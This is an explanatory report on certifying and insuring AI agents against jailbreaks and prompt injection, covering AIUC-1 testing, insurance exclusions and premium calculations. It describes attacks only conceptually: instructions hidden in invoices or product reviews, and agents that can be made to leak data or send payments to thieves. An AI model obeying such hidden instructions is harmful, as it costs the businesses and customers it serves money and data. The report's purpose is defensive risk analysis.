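International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020 after hackers used an administrator's username and password. ICS later applied to Travelers for cyber insurance, disclosing the attack and saying it had improved its security. Its chief executive and a person responsible for network security signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access.

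Travelers issued a one-year policy from 4 April 2022. In May, ransomware hit ICS again. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers said its investigators found that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, not the server or any other digital asset. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy from the start, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known this.

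In August, ICS agreed to join its insurer in asking the court to declare the policy void "from its inception", with no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS therefore lost its cover for the May attack, and would have lost it for an unrelated claim too. Because the parties settled, the judge never decided whether the statement was false or how much it mattered, so the case is a weak legal precedent.

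The Travelers case is still a useful warning to anyone who signs a security statement. Travelers' argument depended on whether the answer had affected its decision to sell the policy, not on whether MFA predicts claims. The statement was also partly true, because ICS did use MFA in one place. The vendor of the customer-service assistant could make a similar mistake by telling an insurer that filters screen every request, when they screen chat messages but not the emails the assistant reads.

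## What today's AI certificates and insurance policies rely on

Vendors can now buy certificates and insurance specifically for AI. One certificate, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 and also arranges insurance for companies it certifies. An insurer that accepts an AIUC-1 certificate relies partly on the results of simulated attacks.

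### The tests AIUC-1 requires

The 15 July 2026 version of the standard appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The standard calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly, using methods such as jailbreaks, prompt injections and simulated malicious use of tools. Under five other requirements, vendors must appoint outside experts at least every three months to test for harmful answers, answers outside the product's purpose, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations (made-up answers) and unauthorised use of tools.

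None of these testing requirements sets a pass mark or specifies how many attacks testers must try, how much effort they must spend or whether they must adapt their attacks. A vendor could meet the requirements as written by running 1,000 fixed attacks or by hiring experts to attack its product for a week. AIUC may apply stricter criteria when deciding whether to issue a certificate, so a buyer should ask what they are.

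The standard requires vendors to decide which changes to their system need formal approval, and gives a change of "+/-10% performance on evals" as one example. That margin is too wide for attack tests. If an assistant goes from blocking 99% of attacks to blocking 90%, its score falls by less than 10%, but ten times as many attacks succeed.

The requirement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is looser than the testing requirements. Vendors must "implement or document guardrails", so a vendor could perhaps comply by describing the safeguards its model provider already has. That may be reasonable for a retailer's chatbot, but a certificate earned this way is weak evidence about whether someone could jailbreak the product for help with a weapon.

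Quarterly testing has an advantage over yearly testing. In the invented example used earlier, a vendor's assistant undergoes an average of 1.5 changes a year that would invalidate a test result. At that rate, the latest result would still hold on about 83% of days with quarterly tests, compared with 52% with yearly tests. This assumes the vendor fixes whatever each test finds, so every quarter starts with a good result.

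Between these tests, vendors must run their own tests before making changes that need formal approval, such as switching models or removing a filter. The standard does not require them to bring the outside testers back early. In the same filing, AIUC gives banks stricter advice, recommending a targeted reassessment after changes to an agent's tools, permissions or transaction limits, or to the threats it faces.

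The certificate lasts 12 months, and the holder must complete the quarterly tests to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. Two vendors certified a few months apart may therefore have met quite different requirements, so a buyer should ask which version applies.

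It is less clear what happens when a vendor fails a quarterly test. The standard tells vendors to assign an owner and a deadline for each repair, but Mindgard says AIUC has not published a grace period or a procedure for fixing the problem. AIUC's filing does cite a web page on maintaining certification, so a buyer should ask AIUC for the current rules, especially whether a failure suspends the certificate and whether anyone tells the vendor's customers and insurer.

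### The ElevenLabs certificate and policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced on 11 February 2026 that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate and a linked insurance policy (PR Newswire, 2026). ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". TBPN Digest's interview summary, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), adds some details about the policy.

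| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| How many tests did the agents face? | 5,835 |
| What were the tests like? | Simulations modelled on documented AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injections |
| Did the attacks adapt to the agents' answers? | ElevenLabs does not say |
| How many tests did the agents fail? | ElevenLabs does not say |
| What does the policy cover? | Financial loss from hallucinations, and data leakage |
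| What are the premium, limit and exclusions? | ElevenLabs does not say |
| Who pays the claims? | ElevenLabs does not name the insurer |

The most prominent figure in the announcement, the number of tests, means little without the number of failures. The average category contains only about 417 tests. Even if the agents had passed all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 100 attempts of the same kind.

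Many of the tests are also similar to one another. Mindgard explains that AIUC's "5,000+ scenarios" include many versions of the same attack, such as a prompt injection in several languages. As with the customer-service vendor's 50 techniques, the number of distinct techniques would be a better guide than the number of scenarios to how the agents will handle a new technique.

ElevenLabs' certificate may not cover agents that other companies build on its platform. ElevenLabs says such agents are up to 75% of the way towards certification, and offers to help customers finish the process. One customer took four weeks to certify an agent that answers questions about property. AIUC likewise tells banks that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use of the product is properly configured.

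ElevenLabs calls the policy the first of its kind, which is fair if it means the first linked to AIUC-1. But Armilla launched AI liability insurance in April 2025, according to Leung and colleagues.

The missing details don't show that the test was weak or the policy poor. Companies rarely publish their insurance terms, and ElevenLabs may have given its insurer far more information than it gave the public. AIUC-1 also calls for vendors to limit public disclosure of performance metrics and system configurations, because attackers could use them. Buyers can ask to see the results under a confidentiality agreement.

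### AIUC's case for testing before there are losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI agents have produced few, so AIUC generates evidence by attacking the agents. ElevenLabs says in its announcement that certification produces the "empirical risk profiles" insurers need. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand" in creating confidence.

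The argument for relying on a jailbreak test is strongest when an underwriter is comparing two applicants. If the same testers extract customer records from one agent in an hour but fail to do so with another after a week, the first is probably the worse risk, even if nobody has ever filed a claim. Testing can also find a specific problem, such as a refund tool without a spending limit, that the vendor can fix before the policy starts.

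A jailbreak test is much weaker as a basis for setting the premium, because it helps estimate only the success rate in the earlier loss calculation. The comparison with fire is also imperfect because attackers can adapt to new defenses, while fire does not adapt when a builder switches from wood to brick.

AIUC conducts the tests and helps to arrange the insurance, so it could eventually check its own argument by comparing the claims of customers whose agents did well with those of customers whose agents did badly. This would improve on cyber insurance, where research has hardly ever linked test results to claims, but it would take time. Suppose AIUC had 200 customers with good results, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, and 200 with poor results, each with a 2% chance. It would expect two claims a year from the first group and four from the second, a difference that random variation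 could easily produce or hide.

### Zeltser's objections

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three concerns about the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

The first is scope, because AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so each vendor decides what the term includes and which product to submit. The customer-service vendor could certify the version of its assistant that only answers questions, then advertise the certificate to retailers who buy the version that issues refunds. AIUC proposed a definition in its July filing, but as an addition to the Financial Stability Board's glossary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, a public entry for one certified company, refers to "a specific AI system or product" in its description of AIUC-1. A buyer can therefore ask exactly which product, tools and model versions the certificate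 covers.

Zeltser also points out that vendors choose and pay their auditors, who compete for repeat business and may be tempted to be lenient. The same is true of SOC 2 and most older security schemes. In AIUC-1, the auditors review documents, settings and other evidence, while AIUC runs the attack tests itself. A lenient auditor could therefore overlook a poor approval process but would have less effect on the attack results.

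Zeltser is most concerned that the same company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high. AIUC also earns more if more companies pass.

AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than an ordinary insurer has. Mindgard says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the cover and sets prices for licensed partners, such as Beazley, which pay the claims. It earns a commission, which may include a bonus when losses are low.

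Suppose a customer pays a premium of $100,000, from which AIUC earns a fixed commission of $15,000 and a possible bonus of $10,000. If an attack leads to a $2 million claim, the insurer pays the claim and AIUC loses the bonus. AIUC has more at stake in the long run, because an insurer that keeps losing money on certified agents can end the partnership. The insurer also has a good reason to examine the test results itself instead of relying on the certificate.

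The list of auditors has grown. Sensiba, an accounting firm, names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors in the scheme. Sensiba itself has provisional accreditation while it completes an audit under observation, which suggests that AIUC checks auditors' work before fully accrediting them. BSI, the British standards body, also audits operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. More auditors give vendors more choice but do not make the attack tests more independent, because AIUC still runs those tests.

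In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests miss a kind of attack, they will probably miss it for every company AIUC certifies. An insurer that covers all those companies could then face many claims at once.

### What other insurers need to know

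Other AI policies cover different losses, so their insurers need different evidence. The descriptions in the table come from Leung and colleagues, and the last two columns are inferences from those descriptions.

| Product | What it covers | What the insurer most needs to know | Value of a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A vendor's guarantee to its customers about a model's performance | How often the model makes mistakes on customers' data, and whether it is getting worse | Low, unless the guarantee covers performance under attack |
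| Armilla's AI liability policy | Claims by others over AI errors such as hallucinations, with a limit of up to $25 million | How often errors lead to claims, and how many people one error can affect | Moderate, if attackers can cause the covered errors |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Much the same as for Armilla | Moderate |
| HSB's AI liability policy | AI liability for small businesses | Which AI products the businesses use, and for what | Moderate for a widely used product, but usually too expensive for each business |

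Munich Re has insured promises about AI performance since 2018, long before most companies used chatbots. For example, a vendor might promise that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and insure the compensation it will owe if the rate falls to 90%. The main danger is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training. Drift can be severe even if no one attacks the model. The best evidence for this kind of policy is therefore a regular measurement of the promised figure on new data.

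Liability insurers have a harder job because they may have to pay for many kinds of error. If a retailer's assistant wrongly offers a customer a refund, the cause could be a hallucination, a prompt injection or a badly written instruction. A jailbreak test helps estimate only part of that risk, but an insurer whose policy covers the error regardless of cause needs to estimate the risk from both attacks and mistakes.

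HSB, part of Munich Re, launched its policy for small businesses in March 2026. If an insurer charges a small firm $1,000 a year, it cannot spend $10,000 testing the firm's chatbot. It will have to rely on a short questionnaire and on tests of the commercial products that many small firms use. One good test of a popular product could be useful for hundreds of policies, but because those policies depend on the same product, they could also produce losses at the same time.

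### Exclusions that do not depend on the attack

Some insurers are adding AI cover while others remove it. Verisk, which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, published exclusions, effective 1 January 2026, for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property, among other things. Leung and colleagues quote Verisk's wording, which excludes losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence".

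That phrase does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injections, but an insurer could still apply it to injuries they cause. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a product review, and a retailer's assistant then gives a customer dangerous advice about a heater. If the customer is injured and sues, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. It would not have to show that anyone attacked the assistant.

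W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, went further in late 2025 by filing an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. A separate Berkley exclusion for general liability and other lines of insurance applies to the use, deployment or development of AI. As Leung and colleagues describe them, these exclusions also depend on whether AI was involved, not on how an attacker misused it.

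A good jailbreak test would therefore not restore the cover these exclusions remove. Before paying for a test to satisfy an insurer, a company should check whether its policy covers AI losses. If it doesn't, the company may need to buy separate AI insurance or negotiate the exclusion out of its policy.

A single incident can also fall under several policies. Leung and colleagues describe a chain of compromised account permissions that could count as a cyber event, an AI agent failure and an excluded event under general liability. The insurers would then have to agree on who pays first. Someone who buys cyber insurance from one company and AI insurance from another should ask both in advance how they would handle such an overlap.

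### The map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map which AI threats the insurance market covers. They paired each of 55 threats with each of 26 insurance products, standard policy types and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each combination using the insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
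|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | |

These figures measure insurers' public statements, not their payouts. The researchers count hallucinations as covered if a product page says they are, even if conditions in the contract would defeat most claims. They acknowledge that stricter coding based on policy wording would produce far fewer "covered" results, and they treat 52.7% as an upper limit.

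The "covered" share also depends on which policies and exclusions the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure the share of businesses or losses with cover. They chose 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Including more exclusions would have lowered the "covered" share, even if no customer's insurance had changed. Many of the 55 threats also overlap. For example, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection are separate entries, though they almost always occur together for insurance purposes.

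AIUC's policy, which has a limit of $50 million, counts as covering 44 of the 55 threats, compared with 41 for Coalition's AI endorsement to its cyber policy, 30 for Armilla, 22 for Testudo and 12 for Munich Re. Under the researchers' rules, a broad phrase such as "AI Agent Failure" can count as covering every threat it plausibly includes. Munich Re's low count partly reflects a narrower and more precise promise, which could be worth more to a customer who needs exactly that.

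The counts for exclusions need the same caution. The researchers count 39 threats as excluded by Berkley's exclusion for directors and professionals, but only three as excluded by Verisk's. They included only the threats that Verisk's published wording directly captures, and note that a broad reading of "arising out of" could capture many more. The other 52 threats are therefore not necessarily covered under a policy with the Verisk exclusion.

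An agent has what the security researcher Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta if it can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send information outside the company. A prompt injection can then get the agent to send out the data. The most useful result for an underwriter is that Leung and colleagues found no product whose public materials clearly cover or clearly exclude this combination. They recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance.

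An underwriter can check for the trifecta without running any attacks. If the customer-service assistant reads customers' emails, can look up their records and can write to any address, it has all three abilities. Limiting its replies to the address on the customer's account would remove most of the third ability, and this limit, like a cap on refunds, still works when a filter fails.

### A certificate for the company's processes

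ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying AI risks, assigning responsibility for them and improving its controls. Sensiba, which audits against both standards, says ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. The customer-service vendor could hold the certificate even if testers jailbroke its assistant every week, as long as the vendor recorded the results and dealt with them properly.

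According to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a yearly audit to check that the system still works. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the company doesn't fix serious problems. Three years would be far too long for a jailbreak result, but it is more reasonable for a company's procedures.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has more independent oversight than AIUC-1. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the US and UKAS in the UK, check the companies that issue the certificates. According to BSI, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out the skills and rigour these certifiers need. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives less evidence about attacks than an AIUC-1 certificate, which reflects attack tests by a company with more conflicts of interest.

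Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor has both certificates, which makes sense because they address different problems. A company with a good test result but poor procedures may not notice when an update invalidates the result. A buyer cannot infer from good procedures alone whether an attacker could get the assistant to hand over customer records today.

### What the EU AI Act requires

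The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes AI used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. An assistant that answers a retailer's customers would usually fall outside both groups, so its vendor would not need the conformity assessment described here.

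Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. A prompt injection from a stranger fits this description, but a jailbreak by a permitted user fits it less clearly, since that person is authorised to use the system. The Article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum testing time. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

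Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, so a system can have a declaration of conformity even if no outsider has attacked it. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation approved for the task by a national authority. Products such as medical devices follow the approval process in their own laws.

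A notified body's certificate under the Act can last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five years for Annex I systems, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. The notified body can extend the certificate after a new assessment.

A provider also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Giving a recruitment system the power to reject candidates on its own could qualify. Publication of a new jailbreak would not be a substantial modification, because it does not change the system. The provider would still have to monitor the system and correct it if it no longer complied, but an insurer could not count on the Act to require a new outside test.

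Since 2 August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the largest general-purpose models, those it treats as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Again, it sets no fixed pass mark.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates, and ask any vendor that claims to comply whether the high-risk rules already apply to its product.

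## How an insurer could price a system that can still be jailbroken

An insurer can cover an AI system that attackers will sometimes jailbreak, just as motor insurers cover drivers who will sometimes crash. This works if customers will pay a premium that covers the expected losses and the insurer can survive a year much worse than it expects.

### From attack campaigns to a premium

The premium is easier to work out from attack campaigns than from single prompts. A campaign here means one attacker's sustained effort against one policyholder, whether it takes one prompt or thousands. The expected loss for a year is:

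campaigns × share that succeed × share of successes that cause a covered loss × average loss

As an invented example, take a wholesaler whose AI agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. Attackers hide instructions in fake invoices to make the agent send them money. The wholesaler faces 40 campaigns a year, and one in 16 (6.25%) gets the agent to obey. Of these successes, 80% lead to a loss that the policy covers. The rest come to nothing, for example because the bank blocks the payment. So 5% of campaigns cause a covered loss, and the average loss is $200,000:

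40 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $400,000

The insurer then chooses a target loss ratio, the share of the premium it plans to spend on claims. At 60%, the premium is $400,000 ÷ 0.60, or about $667,000. The remaining $267,000 has to cover staff, commissions and the cost of holding capital, and leave a margin in case the estimates are wrong.

The insurer's results will vary from year to year even if every estimate is right. If its other costs come to $200,000, it has $467,000 left for claims, which is enough for two losses but not three. If the campaigns are independent, the wholesaler will have three or more losses in about 32% of years, and the insurer will lose money on this customer in those years. Good and bad years mostly offset each other across many unrelated customers, but customers who use the same model may have bad years together.

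### Which inputs a jailbreak test informs

For this agent, the relevant test is one that uses prompt injections. It helps with only part of the calculation.

| Input | Example | Best evidence | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 40 | Logs of blocked attacks, incident data from similar firms | Nothing |
| Share that succeed | 6.25% | Adaptive tests of the deployed agent | Most of what the insurer can learn in advance |
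| Share of successes that cause a covered loss | 80% | The agent's permissions, the bank's checks, the policy wording | Something, if testers let each attack run to the end in a copy of the system |
| Average loss | $200,000 | Transaction limits, past claims | Very little |
| Target loss ratio | 60% | The insurer's own costs and capital | Nothing directly |

The insurer also has to convert a test result into the right units. For example, Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the chance that a single attempt gets the model to help with chemical weapons, so an insurer would be wrong to use it as the share of campaigns that get an invoice agent to pay a thief.

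A test with no successful jailbreaks still leaves a wide range of possible prices. The customer-service vendor's 5,000 failed attempts could not rule out a success rate of 0.06% per attempt. If a campaign consists of 500 independent attempts, that rate gives each campaign a 26% chance of success, about four times the 6.25% in the example. The same test result for the invoice agent would therefore be consistent with an expected loss between zero and about $1.7 million a year. This range does not account for attackers who adapt.

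The number of attack campaigns is probably the hardest input to estimate, because attackers respond to the reward. An agent that can pay out $200,000 will attract more campaigns than one that can pay out $200. An insurer that uses the same figure for both will undercharge the firm with the first agent and overcharge the firm with the second.

### A new attack, a better test score and a cap on payments

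Suppose someone publishes a better attack, and the share of campaigns that get the agent to obey rises from 6.25% to 75%. The share that cause a covered loss then rises from 5% to 60%. The expected loss becomes 40 × 0.60 × $200,000 = $4.8 million, about seven times the premium. To keep its 60% loss ratio, the insurer would have had to charge $8 million.

The wholesaler could try to reduce the risk by strengthening the agent's defences until the current attacks succeed half as often, which would improve the test score. Or it could limit how much the agent can pay without a person's approval, so that no attack costs more than $20,000.

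| | Expected loss, current attacks | Expected loss, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $400,000 | $4.8 million |
| Current attacks succeed half as often | $200,000 | $4.8 million |
| No loss above $20,000 | $40,000 | $480,000 |

The second row assumes that the new attack beats the improved defences as easily as it beats the old ones. It might not, but an insurer has no good way to know in advance. The cap cuts the loss by 90% in both columns because it doesn't depend on how the attacker gained control.

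The cap is also easier to check. A program outside the model can compare each payment with a fixed number, and a tester can try to pay $20,001 and see whether the payment goes through. Rewording the request will not change the result. But if the model is used to check payments against the limit, an attacker may be able to get a larger payment approved by rewording the request.

A cap on each transaction is not enough by itself, because an attacker who controls the agent could make ten payments of $20,000 and take the same $200,000. The wholesaler also needs a cap on the agent's total daily payments, and someone has to notice the theft before the next day's allowance becomes available. Caps also create work for staff, who must approve larger genuine payments. Payment caps don't limit other losses, such as stolen customer records. The closest equivalent for records is a limit on how many the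 agent can read in one session.

Controls that keep successful attacks from causing losses also limit the damage a new attack can do. If the wholesaler required approval for payments to new bank accounts, perhaps 20% of successful attacks would cause a loss instead of 80%. An attack that worked every time would then cause eight losses a year instead of 32.

### Limits, retentions and changes during the policy year

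An insurer that is unsure whether a new attack will appear can charge for that risk and write the policy to limit its losses if its estimate is wrong. The table is based on a one-in-ten chance that the new attack appears at the start of the year. In the last row, the wholesaler pays the first $50,000 of each loss (the retention), and the insurer pays at most $1 million in the year.

| | Insurer's expected cost | Premium at a 60% loss ratio |
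|---|---|---|
| No allowance for a new attack | $400,000 | $667,000 |
| New attack possible, works all year | $840,000 | $1.4 million |
| New attack possible, repaired within a month | $437,000 | $728,000 |
| New attack possible, works all year, with retention and limit | $370,000 | $617,000 |

The possibility of a new attack more than doubles the premium if nobody can repair the weakness, but adds only about 9% if someone repairs it within a month. An underwriter should therefore ask how quickly the provider has fixed earlier jailbreaks. That speed may matter as much as how often the agent resisted attacks in a test.

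The limit makes the policy affordable mainly by leaving more of the risk with the wholesaler. If the new attack lasts all year, the wholesaler bears $3.8 million of the $4.8 million loss. Large AI companies face the same problem on a bigger scale. CSIS reports that OpenAI can apparently get only about $300 million of cover.

A retention also saves the firm money on predictable losses. Without one, a firm that expects two losses a year pays $667,000 in premium to get back $400,000 on average. Insurance is better value for rare losses that the firm could not afford.

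Exclusions are the bluntest response to uncertainty. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A narrower exclusion would often be enough, such as refusing to pay for an attack that the wholesaler could have blocked by installing a repair at least 30 days earlier. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to exclude failures at model providers, or set lower limits for them, before any government programme appears.

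The insurer can also reserve the right to raise the price or cancel the policy after an event that triggers a retest, such as a newly published attack. Many US states allow mid-term cancellation of business policies only for listed reasons and with notice, so a lawyer would need to check the clause. If the new attack is spreading, it would cause about two losses during a 30-day notice period, costing the insurer $400,000, as much as it expected to pay in the whole year. Cancellation also leaves the customer without cover when the danger is greatest.

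A fairer clause might lower the agent's payment cap as soon as the attack appears and restore it once the agent passes a retest. The customer would keep its cover, and the insurer's exposure would fall the same day. The insurer could also link the premium to use, as Leung and colleagues say Munich Re does for its performance guarantees. They describe a limit on each guarantee and regular reports that can reveal a run of failures early.

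These figures exclude lost service, which needs a separate estimate. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the order that led to Fable 5's suspension unprecedented, so there is no record of how often such orders occur.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

A clause that depends on a new attack needs an agreed way to decide which attacks are serious. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

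Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures. The last column below suggests where each would matter in the pricing calculation.

| Measure | What reviewers assess | Closest pricing input |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None for the policyholder's own losses |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | How many policies could have losses at once |
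| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Campaigns per year and the share that succeed |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Campaigns per year |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets the minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if nobody can repair the weakness soon. An insurer would welcome that rule, given how much the repair time affects the premium.

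Discoverability is scored separately from ease of weaponization because a technique can be hard to find but easy to use. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took a specialist months to develop or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. That score can change as soon as someone publishes the technique. An insurer that relies on a severity level should therefore ask for the four scores behind it and the date of the assessment.

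Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This is a sensible measure of danger to the public, since a jailbreak adds little danger if criminals can already do the same thing without it, but it is a poor measure of insured loss. When a hidden instruction gets the wholesaler's agent to pay a thief, the wholesaler loses $200,000 whether or not other tools could have helped the thief. Anthropic also places fraud, scams and general financial crime outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, so an attack that empties a policyholder's account could have a low severity level,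 or none.

Conversely, someone could use a CJS-4 jailbreak to build an attack on a hospital that has no connection to the insurer. The hospital and its patients would be harmed, but the company whose account the attacker used might never face a claim. An insurer that priced its policies by severity level would charge too much for that risk and too little for fraudulent payments.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a later proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large AI developers founded. The proposed rating system, also in the style of CVSS, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's measures, so the proposal looks like a successor to the draft. A policy that refers to a severity level should name the rating system and version.

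Neither capability gain nor scope measures how likely an attack is. A separate system called EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be more useful to an underwriter than a finer severity scale, because it would help the underwriter estimate the number of campaigns.

### Customers who know more than the insurer

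Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to have losses are also the most likely to buy insurance. Suppose half of all wholesalers have strict payment limits and an expected loss of $100,000 a year, while the other half have loose limits and an expected loss of $700,000. The average is $400,000, so an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $667,000 to meet its target. The firms with strict limits decline to pay that much to cover $100,000 of expected losses. Only the firms with loose limits remain, and the insurer has to raise the premium to about $1.17 million to meet the same target.

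CSIS considers this kind of missing information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers often cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. The dispute between Travelers and ICS over multi-factor authentication shows why an insurer should also check the important answers itself.

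Jailbreak tests can help an insurer sort its applicants. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, so their results can be compared. An insurer could reasonably ask more questions of an applicant that uses one of the two weaker models. But the insurer cannot use this comparison to distinguish between two wholesalers that use the same model with different payment limits, and in the example those limits account for the whole difference in risk.

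Applicants can also choose which results to show. If an agent has a 30% chance of getting through a week of expert attacks without being jailbroken, a vendor that commissions five separate tests has an 83% chance of getting at least one clean report. The insurer should ask for every test from the past year, including any that the vendor stopped early.

Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a customer takes less care because the insurer will pay. Suppose the wholesaler has the $20,000 cap, and approving larger payments by hand costs it $100,000 a year in staff time. Without insurance, the wholesaler has good reason to keep the cap, because removing it would add $360,000 a year in expected losses.

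Suppose the wholesaler has a policy with a $50,000 retention. With the cap, it bears two losses of $20,000 a year, or $40,000. Without the cap, it bears the first $50,000 of each of two larger losses, or $100,000. Removing the cap adds $60,000 to the wholesaler's losses but saves $100,000 in staff time, leaving it $40,000 better off. The insurer's expected cost rises from zero to $300,000.

In this case the retention is too small to keep the customer careful. The insurer could raise the retention, but it would do better to make the cap a condition of cover and require notice before anyone changes the cap. Ning's study of cyber insurance found no sign that firms became riskier after buying cover, which suggests that moral hazard may be a smaller problem than adverse selection. Still, a company can change an AI agent's permissions in minutes, much faster than it can rebuild its network.

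### Should controls come before coverage?

Leung and colleagues argue that some agents need safer designs before insurance makes sense. Their main example is an agent that can access private data, read material from strangers and send information out, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. Losses from such an agent follow from a design the customer chose, so they are not purely a matter of chance. Filters don't solve the problem. The paper puts their accuracy at roughly 95% on known patterns. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Leung and colleagues warn that buying AI insurance is no substitute for removing one of the three abilities.

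One reason to price by configuration is that a weak design does not make a large loss certain. Someone still has to attack the agent, and the damage depends on what the agent can do. For example, if the new attack is in circulation and 60% of campaigns against the invoice agent cause a loss, there would be 24 losses a year.

| Largest possible loss per attack | Expected loss per year | Premium at a 60% loss ratio |
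|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4.8 million | $8 million |
| $20,000 | $480,000 | $800,000 |
| $2,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |

The agent is equally easy to attack in all three rows. Hardly any wholesaler would pay the $8 million in the first row, so controls have to be in place before the insurer can sell a policy there. In the last row, the insurer can cover an agent that fails most of the time, although the wholesaler might prefer to bear such small losses itself.

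Prices also let firms weigh the benefits of an ability against its risk. If an agent's ability to message outsiders earns a company $1 million a year and adds $200,000 to its premium, the company should probably keep the ability and pay the higher premium. A rule that no agent may have all three abilities would prevent the company from making that choice. Insurers have used prices similarly for fire safety. CSIS notes that they grade how strictly each American community enforces its building codes and set premiums accordingly.

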